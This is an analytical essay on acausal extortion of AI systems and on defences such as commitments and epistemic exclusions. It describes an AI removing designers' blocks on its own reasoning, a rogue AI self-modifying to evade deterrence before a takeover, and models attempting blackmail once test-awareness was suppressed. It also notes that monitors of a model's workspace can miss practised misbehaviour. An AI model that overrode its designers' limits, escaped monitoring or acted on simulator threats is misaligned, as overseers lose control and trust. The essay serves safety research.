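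Wyeth was sceptical but now thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw. He was persuaded by the fact that Solomonoff induction allows its data to come from anywhere in a universe, even the inside of a star. It has no built-in assumption that a predictor runs on a computer, or that computers are found on inhabited planets. The explanation with simulators needs almost no extra information to account for this, because simulators only care about places where someone makes decisions.

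He still lists many conditions that would have to hold. The simulators' universe must be simple and must produce life fairly early. Its inhabitants must have huge computers, care a great deal about other universes, and perhaps coordinate with rivals. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. Christiano also thinks the problem is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because an AI that contains hypotheses much smarter than itself is using its resources badly.

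However, an AI may be vulnerable to this kind of manipulation even if it doesn't use the Solomonoff prior. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), Matolcsi imagines an honest AI, used only for predictions, whose owners ask whether they will be glad in ten years that they went to war with some aliens. By any normal calculation, they will. But the AI then considers Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation. If it is in one, what happens over the next ten years depends on what the simulators want.

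### Kosoy's account and her remedy

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, also thinks the problem goes beyond Solomonoff induction. In her review of Xu's essay, she tells a story about a woman who wakes up with no memories, surrounded by seven wizards. They call her the Holy One and beg her to save their world. The woman finds she strongly wants to help whoever summoned her, and she soon sees how to do what the wizards ask.

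But she keeps wondering why she is the Holy One and not a milkmaid in a nearby village. She works out which kinds of simple universe produce civilisations and what those civilisations want, a study that Kosoy calls *metacosmology*. She finds that many of these civilisations would simulate a world like this one from the Holy One's point of view. She concludes that these simulators are the ones who summoned her, and sets out to serve them instead of the wizards.

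According to Kosoy, an AI is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, is clever enough to do metacosmology, and is *cartesian*, meaning that its hypotheses are about its own observations and actions. Each hypothesis of a cartesian AI must include both a description of the world and a *bridge rule*, which states how events in that world produce the AI's observations. The true hypothesis needs many bits for its bridge rule, but simulators can deliberately place the AI's observations where a short rule is enough to locate them, so that the simplest explanation of what the AI sees is that they are simulating it.

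Her remedy is *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which she developed with Alex Appel and discusses in the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022). Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. In the physicalist version, a hypothesis describes a physical world and the computations that run in it. It gives no special place to the AI's point of view, so it needs no bridge rule. Hypotheses with simulators remain possible, but they lose their enormous advantage in simplicity.

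The AI could use a *confidence threshold*, acting only when all its fairly probable hypotheses agree and otherwise asking a human. For a cartesian AI, this fails at any threshold, because the AI never acts if every slight disagreement stops it, and it may ignore the true hypothesis if it ignores improbable ones. Christiano put the limit at about 30 bits. If the true hypothesis is longer than the malign ones by more than that, its probability falls below about one in a billion, and no usable threshold will include it.

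Christiano doubted that removing bridge rules would bring the true hypothesis within 30 bits, since the simulators would still gain by targeting important decisions. Kosoy asked what a hypothesis with simulators could explain about the laws of physics that the true one couldn't. If it did explain something, such as the exact value of a physical constant that simulators like, she thought the AI would be right to take it seriously. She also suspected that an AI and its user would come to agree about the world if both reasoned as she proposed, but she hadn't proved it.

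Another commenter pointed out that Kosoy herself doesn't believe the attackers' story, so a clever AI might not either. Kosoy replied that the story's appeal depends on who is considering it. Simulators have a reason to target the Holy One but not a milkmaid, and perhaps they likewise have a reason to target a powerful AI but not its user. The same commenter doubted that programmers could control an AI's hypotheses so finely. This is a serious problem for the remedy, because developers train today's AI systems on examples and don't write out the systems' hypotheses or bridge rules.

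### How the agent could know

If the AI with the reserve has none of the special features of Solomonoff induction, it needs some reason to think that someone far away has copied it. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that very advanced civilisations probably exist somewhere, since the universe may be infinite and some physical theories imply that there are many universes. In the LessWrong question *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a newcomer to the site describes an alien who controls a superintelligence and uses it to torture copies of people who don't do what he wants. The newcomer argues that such an alien certainly exists if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true.

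Even if the alien does exist, he may matter very little. An AI that accepts self-indication weights the copies in each branch of the quantum world by the branch's probability. If the alien's branch has a weight of 10⁻²⁰, he needs more than 5 × 10²⁰ copies before the AI should comply. Bostrom notes that the weighted number of copies is no higher under many-worlds than under a single-world interpretation.

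The many-worlds interpretation matters to an AI that uses self-sampling with a narrow reference class. If every branch is real, the copies certainly exist, so doubt about their existence no longer limits the AI's credence that it is one of them. In Bostrom's example, a fair quantum coin decides whether a simulator arises who will make vast numbers of simulations. If there is only one world, we might put our chance of being in a simulation at about 50%, but under many-worlds it is close to 100%.

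The AI also has to know what the simulator wants, which is harder. The questioner calls the alien's demand only "action X". He argues that aliens would share some intermediate goals, whatever else they wanted, so their demands wouldn't be random. But even if the AI is confident that most simulators want resources and safety, it can't tell whether they would prefer it to pay the 1,000 or keep it.

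Giving the copies a hint wouldn't help the simulator, because the original never gets the hint and is the only instance the simulator needs to influence. An instance that notices a real hint can conclude that it is a copy, and one that notices none can conclude that it isn't a copy with a hint.

There is one exception. Suppose one original in a million happens to see something that looks like a demand. A simulator could copy exactly those originals, and they couldn't tell whether what they saw was an accident or a real message. This would give the simulator power over those originals. To have power over the others, it would need a demand they could work out without help.

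A simulator can let a copy's world run normally until the copy decides, and only then reward or punish the copy or change the laws of physics. The copy learns nothing from these interventions while it is deciding.

### Rival simulators

If there are many simulators, some may want the opposite of what others want. Suppose the AI expects one simulator to run 600 copies of it and take 200 from each copy that refuses to pay, while a rival runs 595 copies and takes 200 from each copy that pays. If the AI refuses, the total loss is 600 × 200, or 120,000. If it pays, the rival's copies lose 595 × 200, or 119,000, and the original loses 1,000. The total is again 120,000, so the AI is indifferent between paying and refusing.

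As in the brain race, 595 copies on each side cancel out, and only the surplus of five counts. The AI in this example should be more than 99.9% confident that it is a copy, but that alone gives it no reason to pay.

| Copies that lose 200 by refusing | Copies that lose 200 by paying | Total loss from refusing | Total loss from paying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Neither |
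| 600 | 595 | 120,000 | 120,000 | Neither |
| 600 | 600 | 120,000 | 121,000 | Refuse |
| 600 | 540 | 120,000 | 109,000 | Pay |
| 510,000 | 490,000 | 102,000,000 | 98,001,000 | Pay |

The last row shows the limits of this defence. If the AI expects a million copies and thinks they split 51 to 49 in favour of paying, the surplus is 20,000 and it should pay. The rivals protect it only if the two sides are within five copies of each other, and so close a balance would be a strange coincidence with numbers this large. But an AI with no idea which side is larger should expect a surplus of zero, so it keeps its money.

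So the AI needs at least a slight reason to think that the simulators lean a particular way. Xu suggests that the simplest universe may dominate the Solomonoff prior, so one civilisation's wishes would outweigh the rest. Alternatively, a hundred equally influential civilisations could each exert influence with a probability of 1%, to avoid interfering with each other. Bostrom thinks that advanced civilisations might come to share values, or coordinate by predicting one another. Dai expects an AI in this position to study which way the simulators lean instead of assuming that their preferences cancel out.

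These are reasons to expect an imbalance, but none of them indicates its direction. An AI that accepts Bostrom's point still has to find out whether the shared values favour paying. In Xu's lottery, a Solomonoff predictor would find out which civilisation had drawn the winning ticket, because it runs every program. An ordinary AI can only estimate what such civilisations do on average, so for it the hundred pressures still cancel.

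The LessWrong questioner finds this kind of answer unsatisfying because it seems to imply that you will be tortured whatever you do. That may be true, but if the risk is the same either way, it gives you no reason to do what any particular simulator wants.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known case of this kind is Roko's basilisk, which a LessWrong user called Roko described in 2010. In the popular version, a future superintelligence punishes everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help create it. If they have died by then, it punishes simulated copies of them. The threat is supposed to make you help because you might be one of those copies.

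The argument doesn't explain why the AI would carry out the punishment. By the time it can punish anyone, it already exists, and hurting people can't make it have existed sooner. Like Alice with her button, it would make itself worse off for nothing, unless people in the past had acted on an accurate prediction of what it would do. But people can't model a superintelligence well enough to make that prediction. They would have the same fears whether or not it was going to punish anyone, so it has no reason to do it.

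The questioner on LessWrong tries to fix this by putting the alien in charge, arguing that an alien is easier for a human to model than a superintelligence. That may be so, but nobody knows anything about this alien either, including what he would ask for.

The basilisk demands that people help create it. But people might create many different superintelligences, and helping one can prevent another. A rival could just as well punish people for helping the basilisk. Before complying, you would need to know which of them is more likely to exist and to punish people, and the argument gives you no way to find out.

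## Whether knowledge of a threat spreads through subagents and subprocesses

So far we have treated the AI with the money reserve as a single reasoner, but a real system might have separate parts for reading messages, estimating risks and approving payments. The stranger gets paid only if he influences the part that approves payments. A designer might therefore try to keep any thought of simulations away from that part, or out of the system altogether.

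### When a fact has reached a decision

Suppose the AI consists of a *forecaster*, which reads the message and estimates how each answer would turn out, and a *chooser*, which picks the answer with the better estimate. The forecaster is sure that six hostage copies exist, so it believes with probability 6/7 that it is part of a copy. It doesn't send this belief to the chooser, only the two expected payoffs, about −171 for refusing and −143 for giving in. The chooser gives in because that payoff is higher.

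The chooser has never held the thought "simulation". But if the forecaster had concluded that there were no copies, it would have sent 0 for refusing and −1,000 for giving in, and the chooser would have refused. *Propagation* is best defined by this kind of dependence. A fact that one component has learned has reached a decision if the agent would have acted differently had the fact been different, whether or not the deciding component represents it. (The "fact" may be a mistake. If the stranger is bluffing, what spreads is the forecaster's false conclusion.)

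Some knowledge changes the forecast without changing the decision. With four copies, the payoffs are −160 for refusing and −200 for giving in, so the chooser refuses, as it would with no copies. A component can also know all about a threat and act as if it didn't.

| What the chooser has | Does it represent the simulation? | Does its action depend on the copies? |
|---|---|---|
| The two expected payoffs | No | Yes |
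| The forecaster's full reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| The full reasoning, and a rule to refuse all threats | Yes | No |
| The two expected payoffs, and a rule to refuse all threats | No | Yes |

In the last row, the chooser has a rule that would protect it but can't apply it, because it can't tell from the two numbers that anyone has made a threat. The designer would do better to apply the rule in the forecaster, by making it leave threatened harm out of its estimates. The forecaster would then send 0 for refusing and −143 for giving in, and the chooser would refuse.

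Limiting how much the forecaster may send doesn't help much, because the AI only has to decide whether to pay, and a one-word recommendation is enough to transmit the threat. The forecaster can also transmit it while answering a different question. Suppose the chooser asks how likely its computer is to be running tomorrow, because it would rather spend the reserve today than lose it. A forecaster that thinks it is probably on the stranger's hardware gives a low probability, so the chooser spends the reserve. In probable environment hacking, the dangerous question would be what the programmers want.

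### Keeping a subject out of the AI's model of the world

A more thorough plan is to stop the forecaster from forming the suspicion. An *epistemic exclusion* is a design limit that stops an AI from modelling some part of physical or mathematical reality, or allows it only a restricted class of models there. Arbital's *Epistemic exclusion* mentions that people might want to exclude distant alien civilisations and superintelligences, or the detailed workings of human minds, which the AI could use to manipulate its programmers.

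Ideally the exclusion would be *reflectively stable*, meaning that an AI able to rewrite itself would choose to keep it. When Yudkowsky wrote the entry, nobody had investigated how to build such an exclusion. The difficulty is that most facts are linked to many others. He asks how you could make an AI that predicts everything else in the world very well but doesn't know what is in your basement. If there is a large freezer down there, it affects your electricity bill and how often you go shopping. To predict these, an AI will probably construct some quantity that rises and falls with the freezer's contents, and this will function as a model of the basement without technically being one.

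His other example is a good mathematician that never knows or cares whether 333 is prime. It would have to avoid adding up the digits, because they sum to 9, which means 333 is divisible by 9. It would also need some way to avoid noticing that 333 isn't prime when somebody asked it to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1).

The forecaster could learn a similar stand-in. If its training data include accounts of what happened to AIs that refused messages like the stranger's, it may learn a danger score for messages that mention copies. It could then forecast −171 for refusing without having any concept of a simulation.

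Yudkowsky adds that a partial exclusion may be enough, since people would want it for a practical reason and could stop once it served that purpose. If the designers of the AI with the reserve allow it only models with four copies or fewer, the worst estimate it can send for refusing is −160, against −200 for giving in, so it keeps the money. But the right limit depends on the size of the threat. If each copy stood to lose 300, four copies would bring the estimate for refusing to −240, and the AI would pay.

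### Whether the AI would remove the block

A forum writer used a story in 2024 to argue that a capable AI would find a block on its thinking suspicious and remove it. The AI in the story has a limited task, and its makers have made it care about them and blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences. It reads Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, in which hackers hunt a bandit whose delayed replies suggest that he may be signalling from outside the Earth, and realises that it can't take its own makers' identity on trust either. While trying to work out how to check, it notices that its thinking fails whenever it considers distant superintelligences.

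The AI's makers appear to have added the block to protect the AI. But an alien superintelligence impersonating them could have done the same, and an AI that cares about its real makers will want to rule this out. So the AI removes the block, which wastes its makers' work.

One problem with the story is that the AI must suspect alien superintelligences before it has this reason to act, and the block is meant to prevent that suspicion. The story works only if the block stops some thoughts on the subject and lets others through. Yudkowsky's point about stand-ins makes such a partial block quite likely, but then the AI's suspicion of the block is only one of several ways the block could fail.

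The AI would also be misreading the evidence, because a block on thinking about distant superintelligences is much better evidence of nervous human designers. Distant superintelligences can influence the AI only through its own thoughts about them, so they have little reason to prevent those thoughts. An alien that already controlled the AI might use a block to keep out rivals, but the AI would need a reason to believe this more complicated explanation.

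An AI with a reflectively stable exclusion also wouldn't want to find out what it hides. This is true by definition, so it doesn't help much until somebody can build such an AI. The makers could also tell the AI about the exclusion so that it doesn't come as a surprise, though they would have to be vague about its purpose.

The writer admits that one scenario proves little. He or she would prefer to give the AI sound ways of handling such ideas, but admits that nobody knows how. The story is more convincing as a warning that blocks can let such ideas through than as a prediction of what an AI would want.

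A block can also fail when nothing has made the AI suspicious. There is another story about an AI whose makers have trained it never to think about deceiving them, and whose ordinary problem-solving habits lead it to a deceptive plan anyway. In the stranger's case, it might go like this:

1. The forecaster starts to consider copies, and the block halts it.
2. A monitoring process finds the unfinished work and tries something that has rescued other stalled problems. It restates the problem as a graph, a diagram of points and connections with a cost attached to each.
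3. The graph has seven unlabelled points. Giving in costs 1,000 at one of them, and refusing costs 200 at each of the other six.
4. A general search program recommends giving in.

The makers designed the block to catch thoughts about simulations, so it doesn't react to the graph. If they extended it to such graphs, they might ruin the AI's ability to plan deliveries or route network traffic. The monitor may also investigate why a problem that was easy to solve as a graph had stalled in its original form, which would lead it to the block.

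A designer can avoid some of this by changing what the AI wants instead of what it believes. An AI that cares only about the real world, like the one Kovarik and colleagues considered, can assign probability 6/7 to being a copy and still refuse. It gives no weight to losses inside a simulation, so its payoffs are 0 for refusing and −143 for giving in. Its refusal doesn't depend on a false belief that new evidence could correct. But the designer still has to define "simulation" for it, and an AI under pressure to get good results may come to describe its surroundings in a way the definition doesn't cover.

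### Committing before modelling the threatener

Another proposal, also from a forum post, concerns the order in which an agent does things. In its example, people in 2050 ask a friendly superintelligence to simulate other ways history could have gone. In some of the simulations, a paperclip maximiser takes over the Earth. It guesses that it is being simulated and threatens to one day simulate and torture the people simulating it unless they make paperclips. It adds that shutting it down won't help because something like it exists elsewhere. The people read its code, see that it will carry out the threat, and start making paperclips.

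According to the post, their mistake was looking before they had bound themselves. If they had first committed to refuse every threat and to return half of any harm, the paperclip maximiser would have gained nothing by threatening them. For the AI with the reserve, this means binding the chooser before the forecaster studies the stranger. Once the forecaster has reported, refusing looks worse than paying by about 29, so the chooser has no incentive to commit to refusing.

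The author at first thought this was easy, since an agent only has to avoid simulating the other party until it has committed. In April 2025 the author became less sure, because an agent working out what to commit to may accidentally imagine the threatener accurately enough for the threat to affect it. The author still gave the plan a 75% chance of working, but three days later reported a separate flaw that might bring back the races described in *The Commitment Races problem*, in which agents try to commit as early as possible.

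Accidents of this kind seem hard to avoid, because the forecaster's ordinary work includes predicting who will write next week, and a good prediction of the stranger's letter includes his demand. To be safe, the AI would have to commit before it made any forecasts about people, when it would know very little about which commitments were wise.

The author mentions in passing that the AI could instead commit to ignoring whatever it learns by imagining threateners. It would then have to recognise which of its conclusions came from imagining them. A chooser that receives only the numbers −171 and −143 can't tell how they were reached, so the forecaster would have to keep track.

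### What a subagent inherits

In many AI systems, a *parent* process starts a *child* process and gives it a task, instructions and data. If the parent is part of a simulation, the child is too, because the simulator's computer runs both. Whether the child should suspect this depends on what the parent passes on.

A child that receives all of its parent's memories inherits the parent's credence of 6/7 that it is simulated. Suppose instead that a child receives only an invoice for 1,000 and has to decide whether to pay it. The AI has started 993 such children on ordinary days, and today the original and its six copies each start one more, all with indistinguishable inputs. Six of these 1,000 children are simulated and in as much danger as their parents, but under Elga's indifference principle each child should have a credence of only 0.6% that it is one of them.

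The parent's suspicion can still affect what the child does, even if the child doesn't share it. If the parent tells the child to approve anything urgent, the child will pay the stranger while believing it is doing routine bookkeeping.

Information also travels from child to parent. A child that investigates the stranger and then recommends paying him is in the forecaster's position, and the parent can't tell from the recommendation alone that a threat prompted it. A parent with a firm rule against giving in to threats should therefore ask for the child's reasons. A parent without such a rule is safe only if it takes no advice from the child about the demand, because hearing the reasons won't protect it. Designers also can't assume that agents will stay separate. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had shared information with one another.

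Whether a child also inherits its parent's commitments depends on where they are stored. If the rule against threats is part of a program that parent and child both run, the child has it from the start. If the rule exists only in the parent's memory or instructions, a child with different instructions or a smaller model may lack it.

The stranger needs only one child that can pay and lacks the rule. Suppose 100 children have access to the reserve, and each has a 1% chance of lacking the rule, independently of the others. The chance that at least one lacks it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the stranger can run predictive copies of the children, he can test them one at a time and send his demand to one that would pay. If all the children run the same program, the chance that any of them lacks the rule falls to 1%, but in that case they all lack it.

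The AI could require the parent to approve each payment, but this works only if the child reports the threat, and a threatened child might submit the demand as an ordinary invoice. A spending limit of 50 per child would reduce the loss each time a child gives in. It would also make each child easier to threaten, because under the give-in rule a child should pay 50 when the odds that it is a copy exceed 50/200, and a single hostage copy is enough to push the odds above that threshold.

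### When it helps that the subagent doesn't know

Keeping a subagent ignorant of a threat can sometimes protect an AI. Suppose the AI gives a subagent sole control of its reserve funds and shows it only invoices for work that somebody has ordered and received. If a stranger sends the AI a threat demanding money, the subagent never sees the message, and it doesn't pay him because he has sent no valid invoice. Taking copies of the subagent hostage wouldn't help him either, because nothing he did to them could influence the original.

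Delegation protects the AI here because it is a way of committing in advance, so the AI has to set it up before it reads the message. A parent that already believes it is probably a copy expects to lose 171 if the child refuses and 143 if somebody pays, so it has a reason to keep the decision for itself or pick a more compliant child. The threat then influences the decision through the parent's choice of who makes it, even if the child knows nothing about the threat. The parent must also be unable to overrule the child later, because it would have the same reason to do so.

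The stranger also has to know about the arrangement. If he thinks the parent controls the money, he may make his hostages anyway and hurt them when no payment comes.

Keeping the child ignorant of threats means it will also miss honest warnings. If the data centre announces that it will cut the power at midnight unless it receives an overdue fee, a child that sees only invoices may not realise that it could lose power. Some other component would have to read such notices and decide which ones to pass on, and the stranger would then try to influence that component.

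### Facts that language models lack, and false ones they learn

Several experiments on language models are relevant to how well these barriers would hold. They involve facts about cities, baking and gravity, so they are evidence about how information spreads, but not about how a model would answer the stranger.

The simplest way to exclude a subject is to remove it from the training data. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could recover a missing fact from hints scattered across many training documents. In one task, the documents described a city without naming it. The model identified the city as Paris and used this to answer further questions, without writing out its reasoning or seeing the hints again. Models trained only on individual coin tosses could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on input-output pairs from a mathematical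 function could define the function and compute its inverse.

By contrast, *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) reports that models have difficulty using facts from training to derive knowledge that the training data didn't contain. The two results are compatible, since a model may recover a simple hidden fact and fail at a longer inference. A model needs several steps to work out that it may be a hostage copy, so removing the subject from the training data might have delayed a 2024 model but is less likely to stop a more capable one.

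Models can also learn about themselves in this way. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models described the behaviour researchers were training them to display. A model trained to avoid a subject might therefore be able to report that it does so, which is how the story about the suspicious AI begins.

Designers could instead give the model a false belief, for example that nobody can simulate an AI. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply such beliefs take hold. They implanted 24 false facts in a 70-billion-parameter model, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They then gave it tasks where these facts mattered indirectly, like writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

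Stating the fact in the prompt affected the model's answers on such tasks, but the model often dropped the belief when a second model argued against it. Targeted edits to the model's internals usually changed its answers about one consequence of the fact but not the others. Training on tens of thousands of artificial documents written as if the fact were true worked best. The model then applied the belief to distantly related questions and mostly kept it through four rounds of debate.

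Even this method struggled when the fact contradicted basic knowledge. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly marked it as false when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to find the errors in a text. A belief that nobody can simulate an AI would probably be fragile in the same way, because models know a lot about computers and the stranger would have good reason to argue against that belief.

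Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a small model believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about invented facts, then tested it on new ones. An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag or prompt as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. Under push-back, the belief was weaker than that of a model trained on that fact alone.

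Facts in the prompt may have influenced the original model despite the low starting rate. When that model went along with a fact, it almost always said where the fact came from. Such answers didn't count as belief, but they would count as propagation under the dependence test. Sutradhar and Roger found that their method added nothing in preliminary safety tests, partly because small models often acted on false facts in an ordinary prompt. A threat in a prompt may therefore influence a model that would deny believing it.

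### A shared workspace inside a language model

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a shared channel between the processes inside a single model. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is no longer a leading model. A language model passes its input through many layers, and each layer updates long lists of numbers. For every word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which change to those numbers would make the model more likely, on average, to produce that word then or later. This method, the *Jacobian lens*, reveals words the model is disposed to use even if it never writes them.

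Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model prompts about France and replaced its internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China". The model then gave China's capital, language and continent, though the prompts still mentioned France. The summary argues that if the model had stored the country separately for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer.

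This is good evidence of a shared representation, but the model doesn't seem to use it every time. Across a wider set of countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked well for countries and badly for numbers. It mostly failed when the original concept had been only weakly present, so the model may have been using another representation, or the lens may have missed the right one.

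One of their experiments found something close to the ignorant chooser. The model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width and broke its own lines at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. Changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same change altered one answer from 46 to 65. The length of the earlier lines affected the line breaks without passing through the shared workspace.

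A monitor that watched only the workspace could therefore miss a fact that was influencing the model's behaviour. It would probably detect a model working out for the first time that it might be a hostage copy, since suppressing the workspace reduced the model's accuracy on multi-step reasoning to nearly zero, though the model could still do simple classification. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that misbehaviour a model has practised enough might bypass the workspace, as the line breaks do.

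The experiments also suggest that telling a model to ignore a subject is a poor way to keep that subject out of its workspace. When the researchers asked the model to ignore a concept while it copied out an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the workspace less often than when they asked the model to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it, in which case it almost never appeared. Mentioning the concept could bring it into the workspace almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it.

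The most relevant test concerned the model's belief about its own situation. Sonnet 4.5 read a version of the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's earlier study, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the workspace as it read. When the patterns for about 30 such words, including "simulation", were suppressed, the share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

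This was in effect an epistemic exclusion, and it made the model behave worse. In those 13 runs, the model had apparently been holding back because it recognized that the scenario was artificial, though suppressing so many patterns may also have disturbed its reasoning in other ways. In most of the other 167 runs, it declined because it thought blackmail was wrong, so it would have declined whether or not it thought the scenario was real.

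## How a commitment made in advance can remove the threat

A rule against paying helps the AI most if the stranger finds out about it before he has made any hostages. The protection then works in four steps:

1. The AI binds itself to refuse demands backed by threats.
2. The stranger learns this, either by reading the AI's program or by running a predictive copy and watching it refuse.
3. He works out that a threat would cost him more than he can expect to gain.
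4. He makes no hostage copies and sends no message.

The third step depends on his costs. Suppose he runs six hostages at a cost of 5 each, or 30 in total. A demand for 1,000 is then worth making if he thinks the AI is more than 3% likely to pay, so the commitment has to make him at least 97% sure that it will refuse. If each hostage costs him only 0.05, he has to be 99.97% sure, so a doubtful commitment is much less useful when computing is cheap.

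### Commitments that come too late or that nobody sees

If the AI commits to refusing after it reads the message, the fourth step fails. The hostages already exist, so refusing harms the six copies more than it helps the original.

If the AI binds itself early but in secret, the stranger doesn't know about the commitment and threatens it as he would anyone else. The AI refuses, and the copies suffer. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) also makes credibility a requirement for a related defence, in which designers give an agent an extra goal to draw threats away from what they really care about.

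An announcement alone won't convince the stranger that the AI will refuse, because an AI that always gives in could announce the same thing. But unlike an ordinary blackmailer, anyone who can carry out this threat can also check the commitment. To make a hostage, the stranger needs the AI's program and memories, and with those he can also make a copy to predict what the AI will do. Without them he can't make hostages, so refusing harms nobody. A stranger who has them may not bother to check if he is already sure that the AI gives in, but an announcement could at least give him a reason to.

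An outside party can also make the commitment binding. A LessWrong review, *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, quotes Schelling's remark that a severe and certain enough penalty for paying blackmail can protect a potential victim. Suppose a court fines the original if it pays, but can't fine a copy. With six hostages, the AI loses (1,000 + fine)/7 on average if it pays and 1,200/7 if it refuses, so any fine above 200 makes refusing better. With 600 hostages, the fine has to exceed 119,000. A published law also has the advantage that the stranger can read it before he acts.

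### Comparing the two policies

No real commitment will deter everybody, so the AI has to compare how often it would face threats under each policy. Let t₁ be the probability that someone threatens an agent that gives in, and t₂ the probability that someone threatens an agent that refuses. An agent that gives in loses t₁c on average, where c is the cost of paying. An agent that refuses loses t₂D, where D is the total harm to its copies. Refusing is better when

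t₂D < t₁c.

Here c is 1,000 and D is 200 for each hostage. If t₁ is 0.5, giving in costs 500 on average, and the limits on t₂ are as follows:

| Hostages | Total harm if the AI refuses | Refusing is better if t₂ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 0.42 |
| 60 | 12,000 | 0.042 |
| 600 | 120,000 | 0.0042 |

With six hostages, the commitment is worthwhile if it prevents more than a sixth of threats. With 600, it has to prevent more than 119 in every 120. Suppose threateners test their targets first, but mistake a refuser for a payer 1% of the time. Then t₂ is 0.005, and the AI loses 600 on average if it refuses 600-hostage threats, compared with 500 if it gives in. With an error rate of 0.5%, it would lose 300 on average by refusing.

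This comparison counts harm to any copy as a loss to the AI. An AI that cared only about its reserve would refuse regardless of the value of t₂. The comparison also treats t₁ as fixed, although each payment may encourage more threats.

The two probabilities are hard to estimate because they depend on how strangers choose their victims. According to *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, one advantage of surrogate goals is that designers don't have to assess the bargaining position in this way. The paper also notes that surrogate goals, unlike a commitment never to give in, don't harm the other side.

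### An AI that makes itself unable to understand threats

Nelson's plan for deterring a rogue AI depends on the AI understanding his promise. In 2010 a LessWrong user argued that before such an AI first looked at the outside world, it could modify itself so that it couldn't understand threats of this kind. Anyone who simulated it would see the modification first and would have no reason to threaten it.

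The user described this as a Schellingian argument. In an example from the review of Schelling's book, two people parachute into unknown mountains and have to meet. One secretly breaks the receiver in his radio so that he can announce where he is but can't hear any objection, which leaves the other to do all the walking.

Another user replied with a calculation, which uses three probabilities:

- Pg is the probability that the AI completes its calculation if it leaves the Earth alone.
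- Pb is the probability that it does so if it turns the Earth into computer hardware.
- Pn is the AI's probability that it isn't in a simulation.

An AI that doesn't modify itself takes the threat seriously, leaves the Earth alone, and succeeds with probability Pg. An AI that does modify itself goes ahead with the takeover. If it is real, it succeeds with probability Pb, and if it is simulated, it always fails because the simulator switches it off. According to the reply, it should therefore modify itself only if

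Pb·Pn > Pg.

With Pb at 0.95 and Pg at 0.90, the AI improves its chance of success by modifying itself only if Pn is above about 0.947. An AI that is 96% sure it is real succeeds with probability 0.912 if it modifies itself, compared with 0.90 if it doesn't. An AI that is only 90% sure would succeed with probability 0.855 after modifying itself, so it should leave itself as it is. The user concluded that people shouldn't build an AI that rejects the simulation argument.

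But an AI that understands Nelson's promise would still attack under the same condition. So in the reply's calculation, making the AI unable to understand the threat achieves nothing by itself. This is because the calculation assumes the simulators don't react to whether they can influence the AI. They run just as many copies of it either way, and they switch it off if it attacks.

The first user argued that simulators would react to the AI's policy. If simulators never ran an AI that couldn't understand them, an AI with this policy would always be real. It would succeed with probability 0.95 instead of 0.90, however likely a simulation had seemed before. The reply was that Pn comes from the AI's prior beliefs, and that nothing the AI sees in a perfect simulation could change it. That is right about evidence, but the AI's policy can still affect how many copies of it exist.

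The modification helps Nelson's rogue AI only if the simulators foresee it without running a copy or let the copy finish. A simulator who runs a copy, notices the modification and loses interest may switch the copy off, leaving its calculation unfinished, as punishment would. A hostage copy doesn't have this problem, because it loses nothing if the stranger gives up on it.

The AI might also want its calculation done in futures where a friendly AI won. Suppose those futures have a probability of 0.1, and the simulators run only AIs they can influence. If the AI modifies itself, the calculation gets done with probability 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.90 in both kinds of future, because simulators let a cooperative copy carry on. Nelson's promise includes a reward, which an AI can earn only if it understands the promise.

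### What a causal agent would bind itself to

An agent needs to bind itself if it expects to choose badly when the time comes. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, illustrate this with a case they call Counterfactual Blackmail. An AI has grown rich on the stock market, and an honest researcher who has its source code can predict it perfectly. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus activates after a day unless the AI pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher doesn't want to lose money, so they will release the virus only once they are sure that the AI will pay.

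After Bob refused, Alice had to decide whether to press her button, but this virus activates by itself. If a causal decision theorist finds that the virus has been released, it pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. Before the researcher had its code, the agent would have paid for a way to bind itself to refuse.

The agent's obvious solution is to rewrite its own decision rule while it can. According to Soares and Fallenstein, a causal agent that does this at time t will become an agent that always does what would have been best by the causal reasoning available at t. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes such a successor, which gives special importance to the moment when the original agent wrote its code.

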